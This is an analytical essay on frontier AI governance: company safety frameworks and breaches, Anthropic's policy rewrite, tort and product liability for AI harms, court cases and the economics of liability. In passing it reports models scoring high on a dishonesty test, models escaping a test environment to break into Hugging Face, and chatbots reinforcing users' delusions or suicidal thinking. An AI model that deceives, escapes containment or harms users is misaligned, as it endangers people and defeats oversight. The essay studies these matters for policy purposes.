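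No framework came close to this. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had thought of yet. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as a pause, and few made clear who had final authority.

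Stelling and colleagues also considered an imaginary company that matched whichever of the twelve did best on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The difference was largest for governance, where the imaginary company scored 75% and the median was 20%.

Like the scores for the White House commitments, these grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for the presence of a commitment without judging how good it was. The standard was also SaferAI's own, since the criteria were based on a framework from a paper led by one of the study's co-authors. A young industry was bound to do badly against rules that airlines and reactor operators developed over decades of accidents. The 54% is harder to dismiss, because every commitment it counts was already in at least one company's written framework. But writing down a commitment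 doesn't prove that a company can keep it. Anthropic's top score was for a version of its framework that it replaced a few months later.

### Safeguards applied as a precaution

Safety frameworks have changed what companies do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold in its framework, but staff could no longer rule this out as they had for earlier models. The company therefore released the model with stronger protections, a set of classifiers and security controls that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could use a computer by itself, as "High" in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

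No American law required either decision, so both are evidence about the baseline. They are fairly good evidence because the test results were ambiguous in each case and the company chose the more expensive interpretation. Classifiers use computing power and block some harmless questions from paying customers. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's later rewrite of its policy, has stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections took to develop. Anthropic probably would not have had them ready in time without a published threshold to prepare for.

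On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had made an exception only for the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but anyone who had relied on the earlier text learned of the change only when the standard was about to apply.

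Anthropic has also reported small failures that outsiders would probably never have found. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months in the same announcement, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.

All these precautions let the company release its model roughly on schedule. A harder test would be a threshold that forced a company to delay a model for months while a competitor sold a similar one.

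### Disputed wording at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI took another precaution in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. This time there was a dispute about which safeguards should follow. Writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, Gallagher (2026) argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

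OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy (working by itself on long tasks). Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company also said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so a safeguard that applies only after a model shows that ability might never apply. OpenAI was not operating entirely without regulation, because California's SB 53 was by then in force, with fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaches its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation, and no outside body was responsible for deciding this before the model went on sale.

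Google had a similar dispute that month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation. Gallagher infers that users had spent seven days with an unannounced new model. That is plausible, but Google may well have done the tests it mentioned, which nobody outside the company could confirm because Google had not published them.

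### The limit that xAI did not apply

xAI chose a number, which leaves less to argue about. In its framework of August 2025, the company set a limit of 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model states something that it otherwise represents as false. No model above that level of dishonesty was to be deployed. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. This argument has some merit, since people don't usually ask a coding tool for its opinions. But xAI had set the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher points out that this risk is arguably greater for a model that acts on computer systems than for one that only talks. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models a week earlier, but it didn't. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking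 scored 49%, just inside the limit.

This is the clearest breach of the three, and it happened before any American law required xAI to follow its framework. The breach came to light because xAI had published both the limit and the score. Exact figures, like these or OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, make a breach easier to prove, which gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording. As far as the public record shows, xAI faced some criticism for the breach but no other consequences.

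### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which contained no such commitment. The company kept the ASL-3 protections but moved the more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

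Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing on its own. If Anthropic paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told *Time* that it made no sense to commit unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's second reason is more informative about how frameworks work. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". When finding that a model has a capability would trigger a slowdown that might cost billions of dollars, everyone involved in a close decision has a reason to find that it doesn't. Karnofsky said he did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. His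 account should be read with some caution because he was defending a change he had led, but the admission is awkward for Anthropic because it invites doubt about all its earlier findings that a model had not crossed a threshold. It also suggests that the more money a company would lose by reaching a threshold, the less outsiders should trust the company's own finding that it hasn't.

Williams and Freund (2026), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend the change with reservations in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that their first reaction was rather negative, but that they then considered Anthropic's options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used an escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the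 commitment, explain why and offer something in return.

In return, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. Williams and Freund value both but observe that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for safety work, and worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the extra disclosure.

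The critics' case is mostly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the policy quietly later. But he objects that people had relied on the old commitment, some when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that senior staff had encouraged them to. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise.

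How much Anthropic gave up depends on how one reads the escape clause. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's reasoning was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Williams and Freund are right that the commitment had always been conditional, but the old condition required another developer to go first. Mowshowitz is right that version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold without the recommended safeguards, unless its lead is clear enough to trigger the promise to delay.

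For someone outside the company, the most troubling part is that Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it ever had to pause while others raced ahead, so nobody knows whether the commitment would have held. Version 3.4 still says that "this situation has not yet arisen". A company may still pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did in 2026, and Anthropic added a line in April saying that it remains free to do so.

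### The first threshold under the new policy

Under Anthropic's new policy, the threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and this is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. At a doubled pace, one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. If capability normally grows ninefold in a year, from three times the computing power used three times as efficiently, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled pace.

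Anthropic revised this definition in April and again on 8 July. Since July, steady progress cannot meet it, even if AI is the only thing keeping progress steady. For example, if growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI held it at ninefold, the pace would be double what it would have been without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold reached. It excludes such cases because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which it has found hard to define.

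METR has twice examined Anthropic's findings on this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97. Most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards "not crossed".

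Anthropic's policy required neither review, because it makes outside review mandatory only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model is over the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said in a published report that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. This somewhat strengthens Karnofsky's argument for the rewrite. Anthropic declared a capability early, based on a forecast, when doing so did not require a pause. Under the old policy it would have had strong reasons to wait.

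The declaration also triggers much less. Anthropic says it will log and analyse all its critical development work, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' behaviour systematically. In October it completed one of the goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers, nearly three months before the target date in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had aimed to make the system at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A policy on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The recommendations for the industry at this threshold go much further. A developer should make a strong argument that not even a state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive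 could not get round the controls. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard before it continues.

The finding may not make outside review compulsory, because that duty depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic based the finding on models that do not exist yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy if there is any doubt.

An outsider can reasonably expect Anthropic to follow the procedures in its framework, because a serious departure would be difficult to hide. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm checks once a year whether the company has kept to its main procedural commitments. But the firm does not check whether the resulting level of risk is acceptable, and the board can change any part of the policy by publishing a new version on the day it takes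 effect. The other companies' frameworks offer less assurance than this.

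## Lawsuits after harm has occurred

Most outsiders can only criticise a company that breaks its own safety framework, but someone injured by the company's model can sue under tort law, which applies to nearly every risky activity by default. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. The duty extends to anyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, including bystanders.

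### Three kinds of claim

Negligence is the claim that most clearly applies to AI developers today. The person suing, the claimant, has to prove four things:

- duty: the developer owed the claimant reasonable care
- breach: it did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done
- causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and was a foreseeable result of it
- damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates, usually an injury or damage to property

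American courts compensate purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances.

Product liability applies to companies that sell defective products. The defect can be in manufacturing, such as a crack in one bottle, in the design, or in the warnings. The seller is liable for the cracked bottle even if the seller was careful. For design defects, some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test.

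Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers activities such as blasting, storing explosives in a town and keeping wild animals. The claimant only has to prove that the activity caused the harm. When deciding whether to extend strict liability to another activity, judges consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how much the activity benefits society and how common it is. Judges are generally reluctant to extend it, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

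### An attack on a town's water

Suppose a man with little technical training wants to poison a town's water. He subscribes to a frontier model, tells it he is testing his employer's security, and uses its help to break into the treatment plant's control system. Two hundred people fall ill, and the town has no safe water for a week. The police catch the man, but he has no money. A resident with permanent kidney damage sues the developer.

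Her negligence claim might fail before it reaches a jury if the judge finds that the defendant owed her no duty of care. Judges have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers from liability for crimes committed with their guns, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society. OpenAI is making a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

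The developer would also argue that the crime was an intervening act, which broke the causal link between its conduct and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts increasingly accept this argument only when the misuse was unforeseeable. That helps the resident, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both list cyberattacks among the dangers in their safety frameworks. But foreseeability is loosely defined, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

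She must then show that the attack would probably have failed without the developer's breach. Suppose ordinary hacking tools gave the man a 40% chance of success and the model raised it to 70%. Out of every 70 successful attacks, 40 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is 30 in 70, or 43%. A civil claimant has to show that her account is more likely true than not, so she would lose. If ordinary tools had given him only a 20% chance, the figure would be 50 in 70, or 71%, and she would win on this point. No jury will have numbers this precise, but the developer's experts would try to show that the man could have succeeded without the model, perhaps by using a rival's.

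The resident can easily prove her injury, but she would struggle to get evidence against the developer. She may never learn that the attacker used a model unless the police find the conversations on his computer. To prove a breach, she needs records that only the developer has, such as whether its classifiers flagged his requests and what its staff knew about disguised requests like his. An American court can order the developer to hand these over, but usually only after the case has survived an early attempt to dismiss it. A café owner who only lost money from having to close for the week would probably recover nothing from the developer.

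If she brings a product liability claim, the court first has to decide whether the model is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two 2023 rulings on social media. A California state judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service", while a federal judge in California examined each disputed feature separately. In court filings, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service". If the man had used stolen weights, or a model that its developer gave away, there might be no commercial sale for product liability law to cover.

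Even if the model counts as a product, she must show that it was defective. The model competently did what its user asked, so it is hard to argue that it fell short of a consumer's expectations. National Law Review also points out that design-defect claims are hard to apply to these models because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. Her best argument is probably that the developer could have added a separate classifier to catch such requests, as some developers already do for biological weapons. She would need much the same evidence for this as for a negligence claim.

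A plaintiff who claims strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity would not have to prove a breach or a defect, but this claim is the most likely to fail at the outset. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School notes that courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In a 1985 case about a gun, for example, Oregon's highest court required the danger to come from the activity itself rather than from improper use. Developing frontier models might still count as unusual because so few companies do it, but this becomes harder to argue as more companies build equally dangerous models.

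### The cases so far

Nobody has yet sued over an attack like this. The main injury cases concern what chatbots said to their users.

| Case | Harm | Latest reported position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old who used a companion chatbot | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
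| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), California state court, including *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicides and psychological harm among users; the killing of a user's mother | Twelve cases coordinated in February 2026; still in progress on 1 December |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, federal court in California | Suicide of the man who killed his mother | Judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case |
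| Tumbler Ridge cases, federal court in California | School shooting in British Columbia by a ChatGPT user | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them in September 2026 |
| *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, federal court in Florida | Shooting at Florida State University | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |

The most important ruling so far is in *Garcia*, where the judge held that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of the claims, because the claims concerned specific features of its design. However, the ruling was preliminary, which means the judge assumed that the claimant's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google then settled this case and four related ones, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Character Technologies is also not a frontier developer.

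*Raine* is the best known of the California cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. They allege that the company compressed months of safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes the first eight cases put forward for coordination, five of which were about the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48.

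Claimants' lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). As far as public reports show, no jury has decided any injury case against a frontier developer.

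A federal judge allowed a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide to go ahead, but he did not decide whether the company was at fault. Stein-Erik Soelberg spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court, alleging that the chatbot had intensified his delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to defer to the state case. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that he thought the two cases might come out differently, partly because a duty to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and those may not be the same for self-harm as for violence towards others.

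The Tumbler Ridge claims are closer to the water attack, because the victims were not using the product. The families say OpenAI failed to tell the authorities about the attacker after it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the allegation is true, these claimants have much better evidence of foreseeability than the resident in the water case, where the attacker hid his purpose.

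Most of these cases involve users and their families, and even the shootings are far smaller than the catastrophes that legislators have in mind. The cases usually have an identifiable user and a record of the conversations, which makes them easier to prove than a claim about a diffuse attack. They also move slowly. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so a jury hearing *Raine* in 2027 would be judging a three-year-old decision about a model that OpenAI has since surpassed. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, but politicians and journalists were also pressing it to act.

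### Speech, platform immunity and contracts

Developers have two defences that most manufacturers lack. One is the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. In *Garcia*, the judge let Character Technologies assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

Older cases about books suggest that the result will depend on the facts. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims from two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In 1997 another appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, which no AI developer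 would concede. In the water case, the speech defence would be fairly strong if the model had only explained how such control systems work, but much weaker if the model had broken into the plant itself.

The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from civil claims over content that someone else provided. Social media companies have often relied on it when users posted something harmful. It fits chatbots poorly, because the company's own model composes the answer and the statute does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content. A developer could reply that the model assembles its answers from other people's writing and the user's prompts, but that argument seems weak when the answer is new attack code. Claimants try to avoid the issue by suing over design features and missing safeguards.

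Contracts matter more when the injured party is a business customer. Agreements for business software commonly exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Suppose the water utility had itself bought an AI system for $50,000 a year to run its plant, and the system malfunctioned and caused $4 million of damage. Under such a cap, the utility could recover at most $50,000. In some contracts, the customer also promises to reimburse the supplier for claims that outsiders bring, which is called an indemnity. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the underlying model.

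These terms do not bind the residents, who never signed them, and courts often refuse to enforce a cap when the supplier caused the harm deliberately. But an indemnity can leave a small customer paying for a large developer's mistake.

### Frameworks and industry custom as evidence

A developer's pledges and safety framework can become evidence even when nobody can enforce them directly. Judges and juries usually decide what reasonable care required by looking at what others in the industry do. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If every other large developer screened requests for help with attacks on infrastructure and this one did not, the resident would have a good case that it breached its duty of care.

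Following industry custom helps a defendant but is not a complete defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no reliable radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. A jury could likewise decide that all frontier developers were careless.

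A company's own framework can help either side. OpenAI cited its testing and its published safety scorecard in its defence against the Raines' claims. But if a developer skipped a test that its framework required, the claimant would show the jury that requirement. Most American courts accept a company's internal rules as evidence without treating every breach as negligence, partly because they don't want to punish a company for setting itself a higher standard than the law does. Anthropic's current policy also recommends safeguards for the whole industry without committing Anthropic to adopt them unilaterally, and a claimant could cite these as Anthropic's own opinion of what a careful developer would do. Anthropic would presumably answer that a measure can be desirable for an industry but unreasonable to demand of one company.

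Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Four of the first eight ChatGPT cases make this argument based on California's ban on encouraging suicide. That ban would remain if legislators repealed every AI safety law, but claimants could no longer cite a violation of SB 53.

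Because internal documents can be used as evidence, companies also have a reason not to create them. Ramakrishnan warns that a record of careful testing can show diligence, but it can also show that the company knew about a danger, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Suppose a developer's tests find that its model can break into three of ten simulated water plants. If the developer releases the model anyway, those results will be central to any later trial. A developer that never ran the tests could be accused of carelessness, but not of ignoring the results. This is a serious weakness in the baseline, because outsiders depend on developers to discover the risks.

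### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan nevertheless argues that negligence should be the main basis for developers' liability. Negligence covers far more situations than product liability, including models that a company uses only internally and weights that it fails to protect from theft. In 2024 he and his co-authors imagined a computer worm escaping from a developer's test environment and spreading to millions of machines. Two years later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A developer can be careless in such cases even if it has sold nothing.

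He also thinks strict liability would make models less useful. A developer earns only a fraction of the benefit its model brings to society, so it would withhold valuable services if it had to pay for all the harm. Suppose a company earns one cent each time its model answers a question about medicine doses, and one answer in ten million contributes to a death for which the company must pay $10 million. Its expected liability is $1 per answer, so it would have the model refuse, even if each answer was worth $5 to the person asking. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the answer was careless.

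The law professor Gabriel Weil, a leading advocate of strict liability, has suggested subsidising beneficial AI instead. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not make any particular answer more profitable. In the example, the company would still lose 99 cents on each answer, however large its grant. A subsidy for each useful type of answer could work in theory but would be extremely hard to administer.

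Weil's main argument concerns harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Negligence law mostly examines how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. A driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would call that choice negligent. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under strict liability the developer would pay anyway, so it would have a reason to delay a model whose behaviour it did not understand.

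Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had tried to excuse dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. Developers that have responded to claims about dangerous behaviour say they took reasonable precautions.

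He is probably right that a jury would react badly to the excuse. But the existing cases are a weak test of Weil's argument, because they mostly concern dangers that developers knew about, such as a chatbot agreeing with a suicidal user. A jury would find it much harder to decide whether a model with enormous benefits and a small, poorly understood risk of disaster should have gone on sale.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule that would let a claimant go to the jury without further evidence of a breach if a model behaved in a clearly flawed way. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. He suggests that behaviour could count as a malfunction if it would be a crime or a deliberate tort when done by a person, if it violates society's clear expectations of safety, or if it contradicts what the developer specifically intended. He would also extend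 the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm, so that a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could recover damages from its developer if the developer had been careless.

The rule would be most useful when a model does something harmful on its own initiative, and it would help the resident less. A human consultant who believed the attacker's story would probably have committed no crime, so the model's help might not count as a malfunction under the first test. Her claim would be stronger under the third test if the developer had trained the model never to attack a working water plant without proof of permission.

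The Future of Life Institute would go further for the largest harms. In July 2026 it published a model bill, a draft for legislators to adapt, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm". The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over a year. Claimants would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not argue that its model had acted on its own. Contracts that made other companies indemnify a frontier developer would be void. A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions.

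The water attack injured too few people to meet the numerical thresholds, but it might qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The resident would then need to prove only that the model had caused her injury, though she could still lose if the man might have succeeded without its help.

Because the bill is limited to catastrophes, it largely avoids Ramakrishnan's objection about everyday services such as medical advice. It also avoids his objection that courts would struggle to separate abnormally dangerous abilities from ordinary ones, because it defines catastrophic harm by its consequences. But it covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so someone injured by an equally dangerous model just below that threshold would have to rely on ordinary law. His remaining objection, that strict liability gives a company little reason to take extra care once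 the damages exceed everything it owns, still applies fully.

Neither side in this dispute strongly supports relying on the current baseline. The Institute wants a new statute. Ramakrishnan has more faith in existing law, but still says that liability after harm is inadequate by itself and that regulation before harm is urgently needed.

### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Because it is a general law on defective products, most of it would still apply if Europe had no AI-specific safety rules.

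An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies after an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use, which is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

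In the water case, the attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model also contributed to the harm. The developer also could not use a contract to limit what it owed an injured resident. But it could escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. This defence leaves much of the gap that worries Weil. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

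The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to non-business property and loss of personal data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people and businesses bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European café that lost a week's trade after the water attack would therefore have to rely on its country's ordinary tort law.

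## Why damages fall short for the largest harms

The economic case for liability is that if a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would buy any safeguard that prevented more harm than the safeguard cost, and no official would have to decide which safeguards were worthwhile. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether society can rely on liability or should have a public authority set safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

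Differences in knowledge are mostly a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Developers understand their own models better than any agency does, and a company that expects to pay for harm can act on what it knows straight away. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) adds that the technology may have moved past a rule by the time regulators finish it. But this advantage is smaller for frontier AI than in most industries, because developers themselves understand some of the worst risks poorly. Liability also depends on what victims know. The encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that it works well when victims naturally see how the harm came about, and less well when finding out takes the resources of a state. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, seldom knows which model, if any, the attacker used.

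Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. The largest developers could easily pay for $1 billion of damage, which is enough to count as a catastrophe under the three state laws. A few of them might also be able to pay for the estimated $125 billion of damage caused by Hurricane Katrina. Friedman also cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no company could pay. At that level, the inability to pay clearly favours regulation, and for a small developer it does so at a much lower level of damage.

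The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is another reason to favour regulation. Attackers hide their methods, and a claimant may be unable to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without a particular model. Ramakrishnan points out that claimants may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them, while outside testers rely on the developers' goodwill for access. The standard economic remedy is to multiply the damages. Shavell explains that if victims succeed with probability q, a court should award 1/q times the harm, so that on average the company pays for all the harm it causes. A company that victims successfully sue one time in four would pay $40 million for a $10 million injury. Multiplying the damages doesn't help when the company can't pay even the original amount.

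Administrative cost slightly favours liability, because nobody pays for a lawsuit until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator needs a budget every year. But Shavell reports estimates that the parties and the courts spend a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and a regulator would have few frontier developers to supervise. An agency that cost $500 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

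In the 1983 working-paper version of his article, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little to set the right safety standards, and liability is too weak when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

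### A $5 trillion harm and a $730 billion company

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because that is all they can lose. The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from any real company.

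Suppose a developer is worth $730 billion and its models have a 0.5% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. Safeguards costing $10 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. They would prevent an expected $20 billion of harm a year (0.4% of $5 trillion), so the developer ought to buy them.

Under strict liability, the company pays whenever its models cause the harm, but it can never lose more than $730 billion. The safeguards therefore save it only 0.4% of $730 billion, or $2.92 billion a year. If it considered only money, it would not spend $10 billion to save $2.92 billion.

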